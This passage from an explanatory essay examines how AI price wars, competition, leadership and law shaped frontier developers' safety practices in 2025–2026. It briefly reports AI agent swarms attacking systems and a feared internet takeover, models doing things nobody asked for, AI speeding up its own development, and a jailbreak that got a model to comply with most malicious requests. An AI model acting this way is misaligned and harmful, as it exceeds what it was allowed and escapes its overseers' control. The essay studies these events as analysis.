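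In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and nuclear operators have long used something similar. A safety case requires the people who want to proceed to show that the system is safe, rather than relying on testers to find problems. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The time this adds will depend on whether reviewers can say no, which should become clearer after the first year of decisions.

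The cost of pausing a training run depends on how the developer uses the idle chips. In 2026 customers wanted more computing than developers could supply, so a developer that paused could use the chips to serve them, and the revenue would offset the cost of the pause. Suppose the chips would bring in $200 million at the old token prices and $120 million after a price war. The price war then makes the pause $80 million more expensive. Lower prices therefore raise the cost of a pause, although they reduced the cost of a late release in the earlier example.

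### A call to slow down, and an agreement without a speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, so progress had sped up sharply since roughly the summer. The other was that the Hugging Face attack suggested a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for research on alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend).

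Anthropic committed to only one of the essay's three steps, which is to give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access that employees have. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democracies and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, require others to agree. Mowshowitz likewise concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will not slow down unilaterally.

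Gan's race model would predict this of a company that takes both the danger and its rivals seriously. The commitment still has some value, because on-site inspectors make it harder for the company to drop precautions that outsiders can't see, and those are the precautions that competition is most likely to erode.

On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Musk signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them and assign a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, and its text leaves open turning these steps into law later. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*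 (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so by Gan's analysis developers have as much reason to hurry as before. It also binds none of the Chinese developers whose cheap open-weight models helped start the price war. It could still help with precautions that customers can't see, since an auditor who reports to the board is more likely than a customer to notice a cut in testing. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the example of New York's emissions garages suggests that inspectors who want to be hired again may be too lenient.

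*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that work with embedded evaluators has begun and proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. It also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though the company is not a neutral judge of that.

The essay describes how good practice can spread through hiring. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If this works, a price war wouldn't destroy it, because it relies on competition for skilled researchers, who were scarce in 2026 even though good models were not, rather than on customers who will pay more for a careful developer. However, Amodei also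 says the method works better for the company in the lead, and commoditization shortens the time a company can stay there.

### The people who left

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, according to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

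Robinson's departure is probably better evidence about daily practice, because someone who writes the safety reports sees what goes into them and what gets left out. As reported, both complaints were about what the companies were willing to do, not about shrinking budgets.

People were already leaving over safety concerns before the American price cuts. Jan Leike, who co-led the team to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Resignations also depend on whether people have savings or another job to go to, and whether they think staying would do more good, so counting resignations is not a way to measure safety.

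Those who stayed had doubts too. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did so would give up revenue, though less of it after a price war. But it could still use the model to build the next one, so the race would continue without customers seeing it.

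### Do poorer developers behave worse?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers' safety practices. The scores below come from its December 2025 edition, on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3.

| Developer | What paid for its models | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model sales and investors | C+ | 2.67 |
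| OpenAI | Model sales and investors | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Search advertising and cloud | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | Investors, mostly | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | Investors, with open-weight models | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | Social media advertising | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund, with open-weight models | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Retail and cloud | D− | 0.98 |

Thin profits did not predict weak safety practice in this table. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest grades despite large losses. OpenAI lost about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's net loss was about $7.7 billion, or $1.67 per dollar of revenue, excluding changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar items. Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world, came near the bottom, level with a Chinese start-up whose losses were many times its revenue.

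The grades have limits. The panel can judge only what companies publish or agree to tell it, so the grades partly measure openness. The Institute also has strong views about what good practice is. Another non-profit, SaferAI, rated five companies' risk management in mid-2025 and gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both ratings, but the ratings differ on Google and Meta, so the order below the top two is not very reliable.

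Both ratings also predate the American price war, so they can't show its effects. In its July 2025 edition, the Institute gave OpenAI 2.10, Google 1.76 and DeepSeek 0.37, so most scores rose over the next five months while models kept getting cheaper. Some of the rise may come from changes in the questions and the panel.

Low grades seem to be more closely associated with open weights than with losses. Four of the five lowest-rated developers were giving away leading models at the time. One reason is that anyone who downloads a model can train away its safeguards, so work on safeguards gives a developer less protection if it releases the weights. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent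 for American reference models. The agency was hardly neutral about a Chinese competitor, but bias would not easily explain such a large gap.

Commoditization could still weaken safety overall without straining any developer's finances. If customers switch from closed models to cheap open-weight ones, more of the world's AI use moves to developers with weaker safeguards, even if no developer becomes less careful.

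A developer's home country explains less of the difference in scores than one might expect. The three Chinese developers scored about the same as Meta and xAI, while scores within the United States ranged from 1.10 to 2.67 among companies facing the same federal law.

Leadership probably explains a good deal of that range. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising and could afford any safety programme they liked, but Google had bought DeepMind, whose founders had worried about dangerous AI from the beginning. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they have also made themselves hard to remove. According to Anthropic's prospectus, they will hold slightly more than half of the ordinary votes after the share sale, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will generally choose a majority of its directors. This arrangement protects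 a safety budget from impatient shareholders for as long as the founders want to protect it, but it did not stop the change of policy in February 2026.

Law has begun to matter as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's law and the European Union's AI Act, so OpenAI had to document its procedures regardless of token prices. California's law has required large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model since January 2026, and a delay like Google's in 2025 could now break it. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The three full signers also have the best grades. The code may improve practice, or careful companies may be more willing to sign it, but there are too few companies to tell which.

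### Why the dates can't settle it

OpenAI cut prices and paused training in the same month, but the timing does not show that either caused the other. Any of several other developments that summer could have made a company more careful even if prices had not changed. AI had started to speed up its own development, agents had broken into real companies' systems, public alarm was growing, and the European Union's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August.

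The companies mainly cite incidents and rivals to explain their decisions. OpenAI paused after its models did things nobody had asked for. Anthropic cited competitors when it weakened its safety policy, and later cited a rival's accident and faster progress when it called for restraint. These statements aren't proof, since a company would rather blame competitors than admit it was saving money. But they are consistent with the companies' financial accounts, which show no cash shortage at either company when it made these decisions.

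The race itself did affect safety practices. Tests got shorter in 2025, clauses let one company be careless if another was, and a company withdrew a promise because no other had made it. The theory of close competition predicts all three. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) found industry insiders who doubt that the race can be reconciled with safety at all. They may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI stopped training twice in two months while its closest competitor kept going, though both times only after something had gone wrong.
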